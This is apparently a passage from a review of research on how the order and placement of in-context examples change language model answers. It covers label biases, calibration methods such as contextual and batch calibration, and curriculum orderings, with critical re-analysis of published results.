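If the observed standard deviation across orders is 2 points and chance alone would produce 1, the observed variance is 4, of which 1 is chance and 3 is real, so the correlation between scores on the two test sets should be 0.75. An order that leads by 4 points on the first set should then lead by about 3 on the second. If the correlation is near zero, the ranking of orders on the first set does not predict their ranking on the second. Researchers who have only one test set can split it in half, although chance variation is larger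 in each half.

Li and colleagues tried 128 orders, picked the one that scored best on 1,000 separate questions, and measured its score on the 500 test questions. They also report the score of the order that did best on the test itself. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the average order scored 42.6% across eleven models. The best order on the test scored 46.4%, a lead of 3.7 points, but the one picked beforehand scored 44.3%, so more than half of the apparent lead was luck. On news topics, across twelve models, the order picked beforehand kept 4.7 points of a 5.8-point lead.

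For Llama 8B on DBPedia, almost all of the difference between orders was real. The average order scored 32.6%, the order that did best on the test scored 64.3%, and the picked order scored 63.7%.

The model's answers still depend on order. If reordering the examples changes its answers to 100 questions for which it had no clearly favored answer, a user who asks one of those questions may get a different answer. Chance only weakens the claim that one order is better than another.

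### Long prompts

Newer models can take prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, and two studies disagree about what this does to order sensitivity.

Bertsch and colleagues used five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels. They reshuffled the examples three times and counted how many of 250 predictions changed. On every dataset, the share that changed with 1,000 examples in the prompt was less than half the share with 10. (Sorting the examples by label was a different matter and hurt more in longer prompts.)

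Part of this fall comes from the models getting better at the task. High accuracy limits how many answers can change. A model that scores 90% in both orders can change at most 20% of its answers, while one that scores 50% could change all of them. One of the long-context models gained an average of 36.8 points between 10 and 1,000 examples. The fall still matters to anyone using such a prompt, but it doesn't show that the model has become less sensitive to order on questions that are hard for it.

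Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, studied reasoning tasks, where each example includes a chain of thought, the written steps that lead to the answer. They put up to 128 such examples in the prompt and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across five random orders of each set. On classification tasks the standard deviation stayed low, in line with the earlier work. On reasoning tasks it grew as they added examples, both in Qwen2.5-14B, which answers directly, and in Qwen3-14B, which was trained to reason at length first.

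The researchers then repeated the analysis with a new sample of examples and published the standard deviations. The written solutions came from the dataset, the tested model or a stronger model.

| Model and task | Solutions from | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 (90 in geometry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | dataset | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | itself | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
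| Qwen3-8B, number theory | dataset | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | itself | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | stronger model | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | dataset | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | itself | 1.19 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | dataset | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | itself | 0.72 | 1.13 | 1.62 | 1.16 |
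| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | stronger model | 2.05 | 2.06 | 1.05 | 0.52 |

The same trends mostly do not persist here, although the paper says they do. From the shortest prompt to the longest, the spread rises in five rows and falls in five, and it rises at every step in only two. The results on the dataset's own solutions fit the claim better, with the spread rising in three of four rows.

Five orders are also too few to measure the spread accurately. If the true standard deviation is 1 point, five orders can easily give an estimate of 0.4 or 1.6. One estimate usually has to be about three times the other before the difference is larger than chance would explain. By that standard, the spread rises in one row of the table (Qwen3-8B with a stronger model's solutions) and falls in one (Llama with a stronger model's solutions).

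Noise could therefore explain much of the disagreement. The number theory test has 540 questions. If about 75 of them each had an even chance of being answered correctly, the standard deviation would be 0.8 points, roughly what most of the Qwen3 rows show. The study also kept the developers' recommended settings, which for these models make word choice partly random, so part of the spread may be unrelated to order.

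Noise can't explain how much Llama's accuracy varied when the examples used the dataset's solutions. Even if all 479 geometry questions were coin flips, the standard deviation would be 2.3 points, and Llama's was between 3.6 and 8.1. Its average accuracy was also low, between 22% and 33%. When the examples used solutions that Llama had written itself, with wrong final answers, its accuracy rose to about 36% and the standard deviation fell to between 0.7 and 1.6 points. The task and the number of examples were the same, so whether the model can use the examples seems to matter more here than how many there are.

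Example length is another possible explanation. A geometry example is roughly 800 tokens, about 30 times as long as a banking question. A prompt with 128 geometry examples would be about 100,000 tokens, several times as long as a prompt with 1,000 banking questions, so one study's "short" prompts and the other's "long" prompts are not on the same scale. But every reasoning example in Chung and colleagues' experiments was long and nearly every classification example was short, so we can't separate the effect of length from that of task in their results.

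The type of task alone doesn't explain much about how strongly order matters. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) found that order hardly mattered in classification and simple regression, with a standard deviation across orders of about 11% of the average loss, and predicted that it would matter much more in mathematics with chains of thought. But with eight examples in the prompt, Li and colleagues found that the two maths datasets had the lowest order sensitivity of the seven datasets, at 1.39 and 1.68 points, while AG News, which involves classifying news by topic, had the highest, at 2.73.

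The fall in spread on classification tasks is the better supported finding, since it appeared on all five datasets and Chung and colleagues also saw low spread on classification. Spread may still grow on reasoning tasks, but testing this properly would take at least 20 orders per condition, several runs of each order, and some long classification examples to compare with the long solutions.

### Moving the whole block

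Some of the largest effects in this literature come from moving the examples as a group. Cobbina and Zhou tested ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, placing the block of examples at the start or end of either the system prompt (the standing instructions before a user's message) or the user's message.

Averaged over the models, accuracy on MMLU was 68.9%, 69.5% and 68.7% with the examples in the three positions before the question, 45.2% with them after it, and 33.6% with no examples. Cobbina and Zhou report the most stable and accurate answers with the examples at the start of the prompt, but in their own MMLU tests only the position after the question stood out, with no significant difference between the three earlier ones. Putting examples after the question changes the task, because the last thing the model reads before answering is an example instead of the question it has to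 answer.

One exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which improved on far more GSM8K questions when the examples came after the question than when they came at the very start of the prompt. On MMLU, larger models changed fewer of their answers when the block of examples moved.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), separating the instruction from the text to be classified lowered accuracy by between 6 and 47 points in all ten combinations of five models and two datasets. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change moved accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. The drops in classification accuracy are large compared with the typical 2-point standard deviation from reordering examples. If a study lets the layout of the prompt change along with the order of examples, an effect of layout could easily be mistaken for an effect of order.

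### Newer models

Measurements on the strongest models are scarce. *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, the June 2026 audit of models that handle images and text, includes a small test of Google's Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash. Reordering the in-context examples changed 0 to 0.5% of outcomes on 200 GSM8K problems and 32 to 54% on 156 problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

The low figure is weak evidence about the effect of order, because models this strong solve nearly all of GSM8K, so few answers could flip. The high figure is harder to interpret. The paper suggests that a maths problem has one correct answer while a programming task has many equivalent ones, and that the order of the examples may affect which of these the model produces. If so, many of the flips would be from one working program to another. The paper presents the contrast between the two figures as a finding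 about Gemini only.

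## Recency bias and label calibration studies

Lu and colleagues found that in most orders that scored poorly, the model's answers leaned heavily towards one label. A model that calls every film review "negative" scores 50% on a balanced test, even if its probabilities separate good reviews from bad ones. Part of the order effect could therefore be a shift in the model's preference between labels, which researchers can try to measure and subtract.

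Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced this correction in *Calibrate Before Use*. They found the same instability in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, where reordering four film reviews in the prompt could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Swapping the examples in a two-example prompt lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. They attributed these swings to three biases.

### Three biases in GPT-3

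Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to predict the label that appears most often in the prompt, and recency bias is its tendency to predict the labels that appear last. To observe both, Zhao and colleagues wrote four-example prompts with different mixes and orders of labels, then counted how often GPT-3 answered "positive" on a balanced set of reviews.

When one label was in the majority, the model heavily favoured it. When the prompt had two positives followed by two negatives, the model strongly favoured "negative". Recency could also beat the majority: after three positives and then one negative, nearly 90% of the answers were negative. GPT-3 behaved less like the order-blind Bayesian described earlier than like the halving learner, which also predicts "negative" after these four labels. (The 90% is a share of answers, not a probability, so it doesn't show how fast GPT-3 forgot.)

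Both biases also appeared when the model completed facts such as "Obama was born in". It repeated one of the four answers in the prompt 50.2% of the time, when it should have done so only 24.7% of the time. The model overused the first and second answers by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and the third and fourth by 14.3 and 16.1.

The third bias, common-token bias, is a tendency to predict words that are frequent in the training text. On DBPedia, whose classes are equally common, GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". This bias does not depend on the order of the examples, but it adds to the other two.

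Together, the biases mostly produce a simple shift in the model's output probabilities. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a high probability of being "positive", but it gave positive reviews even higher probabilities. Raising the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%. However, the researchers needed labelled reviews to find that cut-off, and people who use few-shot prompts often have none beyond the examples in the prompt.

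### Contextual calibration

"Calibration" has two meanings in this literature. It usually means that confidence matches accuracy, so a prediction made with 90% confidence should be correct 90% of the time (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026, *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*). Zhao and colleagues used it to mean correcting a model's preference for certain labels, which they measured by giving the model an input with no content. A model can need one kind of calibration and not the other. For example, a model that is 99% confident in every answer, right 80% of the time, and equally likely to err toward either label is overconfident but has no label preference to correct.

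Their method, contextual calibration, takes the empty-pan reading in four steps.

1. Keep the instruction and the examples as they are, in the same order, and replace the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Read the probability the model gives to each label. There is nothing to classify, so any preference should come from the prompt or from the model itself.
3. Run the real query and divide each label's probability by its content-free probability.
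4. Divide the results by their sum so that they add up to 1, and pick the label with the highest value.

Suppose a model assigns a content-free input probabilities of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", and assigns a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the review's probabilities by the content-free ones gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333. Dividing these by their sum, 2.190, gives corrected probabilities of 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes from "positive" to "negative" because the model gave "positive" a lower probability for the review than for the content-free input. With two labels, the method is equivalent to moving the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to its content-free probability, here 0.7.

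Dividing by a label's content-free probability becomes unstable when that probability is close to zero, so *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses a minimum value of 10⁻¹⁰ for it.

The label probabilities a model gives for a content-free input can change with the order of the examples, so a researcher has to measure them again for each order. The table shows invented probabilities of "positive" for three reviews under two orders of the same examples.

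| Input | Order A | Order A, corrected | Order B | Order B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Review 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Review 2 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Review 3 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

For "N/A" and the first two reviews, the odds of "positive" are 3.5 times as high in order A as in order B. The correction cancels this factor exactly, so Review 1 gets the same answer in both orders. For Review 3, the odds differ by a factor of 7.4 because the order also changed how the model read that particular review, and its answer still depends on the order after the correction.

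If accuracy varies less across orders after correction, that is evidence that part of the order effect was a general shift in label preference. It isn't proof, because a correction that raises accuracy towards 100% also leaves less room for variation.

### How much the correction helped

Zhao and colleagues tested the method with five random sets of examples per task, each in one arbitrary order. They averaged the readings from three content-free inputs: "N/A", a placeholder for a masked word, and an empty string. The table shows average accuracy with four examples, with the standard deviation across the five sets in brackets. The TREC task is to sort questions into six types.

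| Task | GPT-3 size | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2.7 billion | 59.1 (10.2) | 79.9 (7.8) |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 175 billion | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) |
| News topics (AG News) | 2.7 billion | 43.3 (8.3) | 71.1 (8.5) |
| News topics (AG News) | 175 billion | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
| Question types (TREC) | 2.7 billion | 25.8 (11.5) | 38.6 (13.2) |
| Question types (TREC) | 175 billion | 60.2 (7.6) | 69.7 (1.4) |

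Accuracy rose in every row, by more than 20 points in three of them. The spread fell sharply for the large model but barely for the small one, and on two tasks it grew slightly. Each set of examples appeared in only one order, so these figures mix the effect of order with the effect of the examples, although people sometimes cite them as evidence about order.

Lu and colleagues applied contextual calibration to every order of the examples in a two-shot film-review prompt for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Calibration greatly increased accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely from order to order.

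Some of the remaining variation may be like Review 3, where the order changes how the model reads a particular input. Some may come from the calibration itself, because "N/A" is only a guess at a neutral input. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with one film review in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the content-free input was "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man."

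Lu and colleagues also have evidence that recency bias does not fully explain the effects of example order. They ranked the six possible label patterns for two positive and two negative examples by accuracy, and found no consistent agreement between models, even between different sizes of the same model. If every model had the same recency bias, patterns that end with two identical labels should have done badly in all of them.

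### Better estimates of the label preference

Later methods still subtract a label preference but estimate it differently. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) showed that "N/A" is often not neutral. On sentiment tasks, correcting with it biased GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, towards "positive".

"Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning" describes a bias that comes from the subject matter, which a content-free input such as "N/A" can't reveal. When GPT-J was asked to label random English words as "hate" or "neutral", it had no preference. When the random words came from the tweets in a hate-speech test, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. Tweets in such a dataset share a vocabulary that the model associates with hate, whether or not a particular tweet is hateful.

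Domain-context calibration replaces the "N/A" used in contextual calibration with random words from the unlabelled test texts, in strings as long as an average text. It averages the model's label probabilities over 20 such strings, then divides the probabilities for each test text by that average. In tests on 24 datasets with eight examples in the prompt, it raised macro-F1, which weights every label equally however common it is, by an average of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. On three tweet datasets with a strong subject bias, GPT-J scored 50.8 uncorrected, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with domain-context calibration.

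This gain may have little to do with order. The test's vocabulary is the same whatever order the examples are in, so removing its effect can raise accuracy for every order without reducing the differences between them.

Both kinds of content-free input work poorly when a query has two parts. If the task is to decide whether a passage answers a question and both parts read "N/A", they match perfectly, and the model leans towards "yes". *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that on QNLI, a task of this kind, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%.

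Batch calibration estimates a model's label preference from real, unlabelled test questions instead of an artificial input. It averages the model's scores for each label over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average from each question's scores. This requires no extra model calls, and about ten questions are enough for a good estimate. The evaluation measured average accuracy on 13 tasks, with one example per label in the prompt.

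| Method | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 66.2 | 75.2 |
| Contextual calibration | 62.4 | 77.8 |
| Domain-context calibration | 65.0 | 76.9 |
| Batch calibration | 74.4 | 81.1 |

Zhou and colleagues also reordered a single set of examples on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. After batch calibration, the order had minimal effect on accuracy. This is the best evidence that most of an order effect can be a shift in label preference, and it suggests that some of the spread that remained after Lu and colleagues' correction came from a poor estimate of that preference. But the two tests used different models, tasks and corrections, and a single dataset is weak support for a general claim.

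Batch calibration treats any imbalance in the model's answers as bias, even when the correct answers are imbalanced. If nine of the ten reviews in a batch are positive, the average score for "positive" should be high, and subtracting it will turn some correct answers into wrong ones. Batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-L's score by about 3 points on each of two paraphrase datasets, which could happen if some labels were more common than others. It also makes the answer to one question depend on which other questions are in the batch.

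All these methods work best when many queries share one prompt. Some systems pick new examples for every query, which changes the model's label preference each time, and measuring it with several content-free inputs then takes several extra model runs per query. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the preference from the examples themselves.

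Before a model reads each example's label in a prompt, it assigns that label a probability. The surprise is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so it is about 0.1 if the model gave the true label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1. Tan and colleagues found that a surprising "positive" example raises the model's preference for "positive" more than an expected one does. They trained a small network to process the surprises in sequence and output a correction for each label.

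With three examples per prompt, surprise calibration raised average accuracy on eight datasets by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Batch calibration gained 2.4 and 1.4 points, while contextual calibration lost 1.3 on the smaller model and gained 0.8 on the larger. The comparison is slightly unfair, because surprise calibration learns from labelled questions and the other two methods don't. An older method that also uses labelled data gained 2.7 and 2.2 points, so surprise calibration beat it by 1.9 and 1.3. With ten examples per prompt, on four of the harder datasets, surprise calibration beat batch calibration by only half a point.

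### Tests from 2026

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) compared contextual and batch calibration on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with two examples in the prompt. The table gives the range of accuracy changes, in percentage points, across the datasets of each type.

| Type of question | Base, contextual | Base, batch | Instruct, contextual | Instruct, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
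| Yes or no (4 datasets) | +6.6 to +11.8 | +6.0 to +26.5 | −0.1 to +3.2 | −0.7 to +5.2 |
| Entailment (2 datasets) | +8.7 to +11.7 | +4.3 to +8.8 | +1.2 to +4.4 | +2.2 to +3.6 |
| MMLU (4 subject groups) | −14.0 to −9.5 | −0.7 to +0.3 | −1.7 to −0.3 | −0.2 to +0.5 |

The instruction-tuned model gains much less, mostly because it started with less bias. On MMLU, the base model's answers were already spread fairly evenly over the four letters, and contextual calibration made them lopsided. Applying it without first checking for bias can therefore introduce one.

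Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether a correction calculated for one prompt format works on another. They used a variant of batch calibration that averages over a separate set of questions (500 in this test) with equal numbers of each label, which avoids the problem of unbalanced batches. When moved to another format, corrections kept at least 80% of their benefit in only 10.4% of cases. A label preference therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the model. This fits with the idea that order can change the preference, although they varied the format and did not test order.

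Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, replaced the usual label words with pairs such as "circle" and "square" and looked for cases where a model gives the same label whatever the query. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and three diffusion models, which fill in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Of 86 combinations tested with eight examples, 45 collapsed to a single label.

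Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45 cases. Batch calibration restored the balance between labels in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. In those 36, the model's scores already separated the two kinds of query and only the cut-off was wrong, as Zhao and colleagues had found in GPT-3. In the other nine, the scores carried no information about the query, so calibration could not restore accuracy. Rearranging the examples could reverse which label the model favored, but only when its preference between the label words themselves was weak. Its preference for "circle" over "square" was strong, and it favored "circle" in 170 of 172 conditions.

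The clearest null result for calibration comes from system logs. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B whether short stretches of log were anomalous. Half of them were. They called a configuration degenerate if the model flagged fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the stretches. Of 24 configurations, 11 were degenerate before correction, 10 after contextual calibration and 12 after batch calibration.

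Batch calibration is designed to balance predictions, but it may have left them so unbalanced because it subtracts the mean, which a few extreme scores can pull away from the rest. If nine queries have log-odds of 2 for "anomalous" and one has −6, the mean is 1.2, so nine of the ten are still classified as anomalous after subtraction. Adding similar, labelled incidents to the prompt for each query did help. None of the eight configurations that did this was degenerate before correction, though contextual calibration made two of them degenerate.

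Majority-label bias can also be too strong for calibration to correct. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label, then tested them on items whose correct answer was the other label. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51 to 86% when the example labels were balanced. For Qwen3-8B, replacing one of the eight examples with a counterexample raised accuracy from 0% to 42%. Calibration still left a gap of 40 points.

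Some pull toward the repeated label is reasonable. After eight examples in a row with the same label, a Bayesian with a uniform prior who ignores the order and text of the examples would give that label a probability of 9/10. But these queries plainly described the other category, and the models got almost none of them right.

### Recency bias can run backwards

GPT-3's bias towards the last label is not a general rule. Tan and colleagues found an anti-recency bias, in which adding an example with one label moved predictions towards the other. This bias faded as they increased the number of examples from 3 to 20. Guo and Yuan switched between odd and even numbers of examples with alternating labels, which changes both the last label and the majority label. Where this affected the answers, it moved them in the opposite direction to recency and majority bias. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*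 (Gao, 2026) traces a possible cause to attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that suppress the most recently seen label.

Other biases can also hide whether a model favors the most recent label. In Guo and Yuan's alternating prompts with eight examples, the last label was "negative", yet four of the five models answered "positive" about 90% of the time. Much of this apparent anti-recency could be an existing bias toward the word "positive". Across all their label pairs, about three quarters of the collapses onto one label were toward the label the model already favored with no examples in the prompt.

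A fixed ordering rule such as "end with the rarer label" could help one model and hurt another. Calibration avoids this problem because it measures the model's label bias separately for each prompt.

### Answers without a fixed set of labels

Every method here needs a short list of possible answers and the probability of each. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that free-form text has no such list. But Zhao and colleagues extended their method to short generated answers by correcting the first token's probabilities over the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With four examples, the largest GPT-3's accuracy on fact retrieval went from 62.0% to 61.8%.

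Calibration is even harder to apply to chain-of-thought answers. The model writes its reasoning first, and its final answer depends mostly on that reasoning. If a different order of examples leads the model to make an error in setting up an equation, calibration can't detect it, because a content-free question has no equation to compare it with. Calibration studies therefore can't explain the order effects that Li and colleagues and Chung and colleagues measured on mathematics, where there is no small set of labels for the model to prefer.

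## Curriculum experiments

A curriculum is an order of examples chosen to help a learner, such as easy problems before hard ones. If a model learns from its prompt somewhat as a student learns from a textbook, a well-planned order should work better than a random one. This could also explain order effects in mathematics, where the answers don't come from a short list of labels that calibration could correct for. Researchers have tested orders that run from easy to hard, orders that move between topics in small steps, and orders that show all the examples of one rule before starting the next.

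### Easy before hard

Someone first has to decide which examples are easy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Learn Step by Step*, did this in two ways. In one set of experiments, five people, from undergraduates to professors, ranked the examples, and the researchers averaged the rankings. In the other, the score came from the model that would read the prompt:

difficulty = 1 / (probability the model gives the example's correct label)

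An example scores 1.25 if the model gave its label a probability of 0.8, and 5 if the probability was 0.2.

The three tasks used sentences from scientific papers. Models had to identify why one paper cites another, how two sentences relate, or which terms are technical. Each prompt contained four or five examples. The table shows F1 scores for the human ranking, averaged over the three tasks. F1 penalizes both missed answers and false alarms.

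| Model | Random order | Easy to hard | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 41.2 | 47.2 | +6.0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 39.4 | 43.2 | +3.8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 46.6 | 50.3 | +3.7 |

Both columns use the same examples, so the gain comes from order alone. But every model received the same sequence in each setting, so the "random order" seems to be a single order per task. If so, the study compared three pairs of orders, and a poor random order could produce much of the gain. The largest gain, 12.7 points for Mixtral on sentence pairs, comes from a prompt with only 24 possible orders.

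The experiments with the probability score are sounder in this respect because each query got its own five examples, so the baseline averaged over many different prompts. The gains were smaller, at 2.2 points for Mixtral and 1.2 for Llama 2. Models without instruction tuning did 7.16% worse on average with easy-to-hard orders than with random ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning gives models the ability to use a curriculum.

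In *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning*, Ma, Jiang and Huang (2025) measured difficulty by the number of steps in a solution. They trained a model to break questions into operations such as "select", "group" and "superlative", then counted the operations. An example could appear in a prompt only if its operations matched the query's first operations, in the same order.

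The study varied the selection of examples and their order separately. It used four rules to choose among the qualifying examples and presented each chosen set once from easy to hard and once in random order. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, averaged over five datasets of arithmetic and commonsense questions.

| Examples chosen | Easy to hard | Random order | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest available | 70.79 | 70.55 | +0.24 |
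| Hardest available | 69.77 | 70.29 | −0.52 |
| At random | 71.70 | 71.17 | +0.53 |
| At most one per difficulty level | 72.37 | 70.11 | +2.26 |

Order mattered clearly only in the last row. That makes sense, because sorting by difficulty changes little when the examples are about equally hard. (The five scores behind the 70.11 actually average 69.72, which would make the gain 2.7 points.)

The gain from easy-to-hard order falls to about 1.4 points when every question counts equally. It was largest on the two smallest tests, at 5.7 points on 229 questions and 4.7 points on 254, and negative on one of the larger ones. The prompts in this comparison were also very short, averaging 2.74 examples. On the dataset with the 5.7-point gain, the average was 1.8, so some of those prompts had fewer than two examples and could not be reordered.

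Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, found no gain from ordering examples from easy to hard. They took one example from each of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems. This is the kind of varied set that did best in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Llama-2-7B scored 4.54% with the examples ordered from easy to hard and 4.62% with them shuffled. This is only weak evidence that the order makes no difference, because an effect is hard to detect when a model fails 95% of the questions. Llama-3-8B would have been a better test, since it scored 22.57% with the same selection method, but the paper compares orders only for Llama-2-7B.

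Unlike these three studies, *DSMentor* (2025) also tested a hard-to-easy order, using an agent that works through data-science tasks. Both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders beat a random order. Easy-to-hard usually did better, though hard-to-easy was ahead by 0.4% on one benchmark. If the benefit came from building up from simple cases, hard-to-easy should have done worse than random. However, the order of tasks also affects which examples the agent retrieves, so this experiment does not separate the effects of order and selection.

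### Small steps from one example to the next

Chung and colleagues proposed that each example should lead smoothly into the next, as sections of a textbook do. They measured smoothness with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Each worked example (question, reasoning and answer) is then a point in a high-dimensional space, and an ordered prompt is a path through those points.

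Their measure, curvature, is how sharply the path turns. If e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on are the points in order, the turning angle at example i is

θᵢ = arccos [ (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (|eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁| × |eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ|) ]

and the curvature of the order is the sum of these angles. Suppose three examples lie on a straight line, with B halfway between A and C. The order A, B, C never turns, so its curvature is 0°. The order A, C, B overshoots and comes straight back, so its curvature is 180°.

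Across random orders of 128 examples, curvature and accuracy had a correlation of −0.547, so smoother orders tended to produce higher accuracy. Curvature accounts for about 30% of the variance in accuracy (0.547²). The correlation was −0.545 in geometry, −0.468 in number theory, and −0.628 in counting and probability.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The experiment drew only five orders per set, and with five points a correlation of −0.55 arises by chance about a third of the time. Random orders also differ very little in curvature. For points scattered evenly in many dimensions, the typical turn is about 120°, and the average over 126 turns stays close to that in every random order. The correlation therefore rests on small differences among rough orders and is little evidence about a smooth one. Averaging over more turns also shrinks these differences, so curvature is unlikely to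 explain why the paper finds that order variance grows with more reasoning examples.

A deliberately smooth order is a better test. Checking every order of 128 examples is impossible, so Chung and colleagues treated the problem like planning a short route through many towns. Each step from one example to the next has a penalty with two parts. The first is the distance between the two examples, which rules out straight paths with huge leaps. The second is a proxy for curvature. It is highest when another example lies directly between the two, because a path that skips that example may have to turn back for it later.

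A control ordering uses the same examples. It keeps the distance term of the cost function and reverses the curvature term, so similar examples are still near each other but the path should turn sharply. The table shows GPT-5.2's accuracy on 479 geometry questions. The last two columns use a second embedding model.

| Examples | Original order | Smooth order | Smooth order, second embedding | Reversed-curvature control |
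|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 75.99 | 81.21 | 80.37 | 72.65 |
| 32 | 74.74 | 78.08 | 78.29 | 73.90 |
| 64 | 75.37 | 80.79 | 76.83 | 76.33 |
| 128 | 75.78 | 75.99 | 75.11 | 74.53 |

The largest gain in the study was 5.42 points, from 75.37% to 80.79%, with 64 examples. With 128 examples, the gain was 0.21 points, or one question. With the second embedding model, the gain at 64 examples was only 1.46 points. The 5.42-point gain is probably partly luck, since it depends so much on the choice of embedding and is the best of 24 comparisons. The average gain over all 24, which cover two models and three tasks, was 1.6 points. The paper's introduction gives an average of 3.81%.

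The comparison with the control gives stronger support. The smooth order scored higher than the control in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 2.7 points. The 16 comparisons come from eight pairs of orders, each tested on two models. If smoothness made no difference, the chance of the smooth order scoring higher in all eight pairs would be 1 in 256.

However, most of that 2.7-point gap comes from the control, the rough order, which scored 1.7 points below the original order on average. The smooth order scored only 1.0 point above the original. In number theory, the smooth order did no better than the original, so the whole gap there came from the rough order doing worse. Someone writing a long prompt therefore has more reason to avoid a rough order than to search for the smoothest one.

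Chung and colleagues also tested whether models learn from the worked solutions. They replaced every solution in the geometry prompts with the solution to the first example, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged. With 16 examples, this did no harm. With 128, Qwen3-14B fell from 73.07% to 70.56% and Qwen3-8B from 67.01% to 65.76%. The models evidently use the solutions in long prompts, as a curriculum would require. But wrong solutions lowered scores by only one to three points, so a better order of the correct ones could add little.

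### One rule at a time

*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) uses a task from a 2022 experiment on people by Dekker, Otto and Summerfield. Each coloured animal has a position on a five-by-five grid. The colour determines one coordinate and the animal the other, so if blue means x = 3 and alligator means y = 2, the blue alligator is at (3, 2). The learner sees the positions of nine of the 25 combinations, one full row and one full column, and has to place the other 16.

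In the blocked order, all the examples of one colour come before all the examples of one animal, or the reverse. In the interleaved order, the same examples are shuffled together. People placed the new animals more accurately after seeing the blocked order.

Llama 2 also did better with blocked examples, scoring 93.9% against 83.0% with interleaved ones. GPT-3.5 scored 96.3% and 78.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant because the 80 answers in each condition came from only five prompts. Blocking did not help when there was no simple rule to find. When the researchers rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that changing either the colour or the animal changed both coordinates, Llama 2 got about 24% right in either order.

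Ordinary training works better with the opposite order, interleaving. Russin and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on the same nine examples. After interleaved training, the networks gave the right position for all nine, but after blocked training they did so for only 45% of them. Training changes the weights after each batch, so learning the second block overwrote what the networks had stored about the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and interleaving prevents it by repeating every example throughout training.

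Blocking doesn't cause forgetting in in-context learning, because the weights stay fixed and the first block is still in the prompt when the model reads the second. This explains why blocking does no harm, but not why it helps. It may help by making the rule easier to find. While the colour stays blue, only the animal changes, so any change in position must come from the animal. Russin and colleagues suggest that blocking helps large language models because people tend to write about related things together, so the models learn to draw inferences from neighbouring items.

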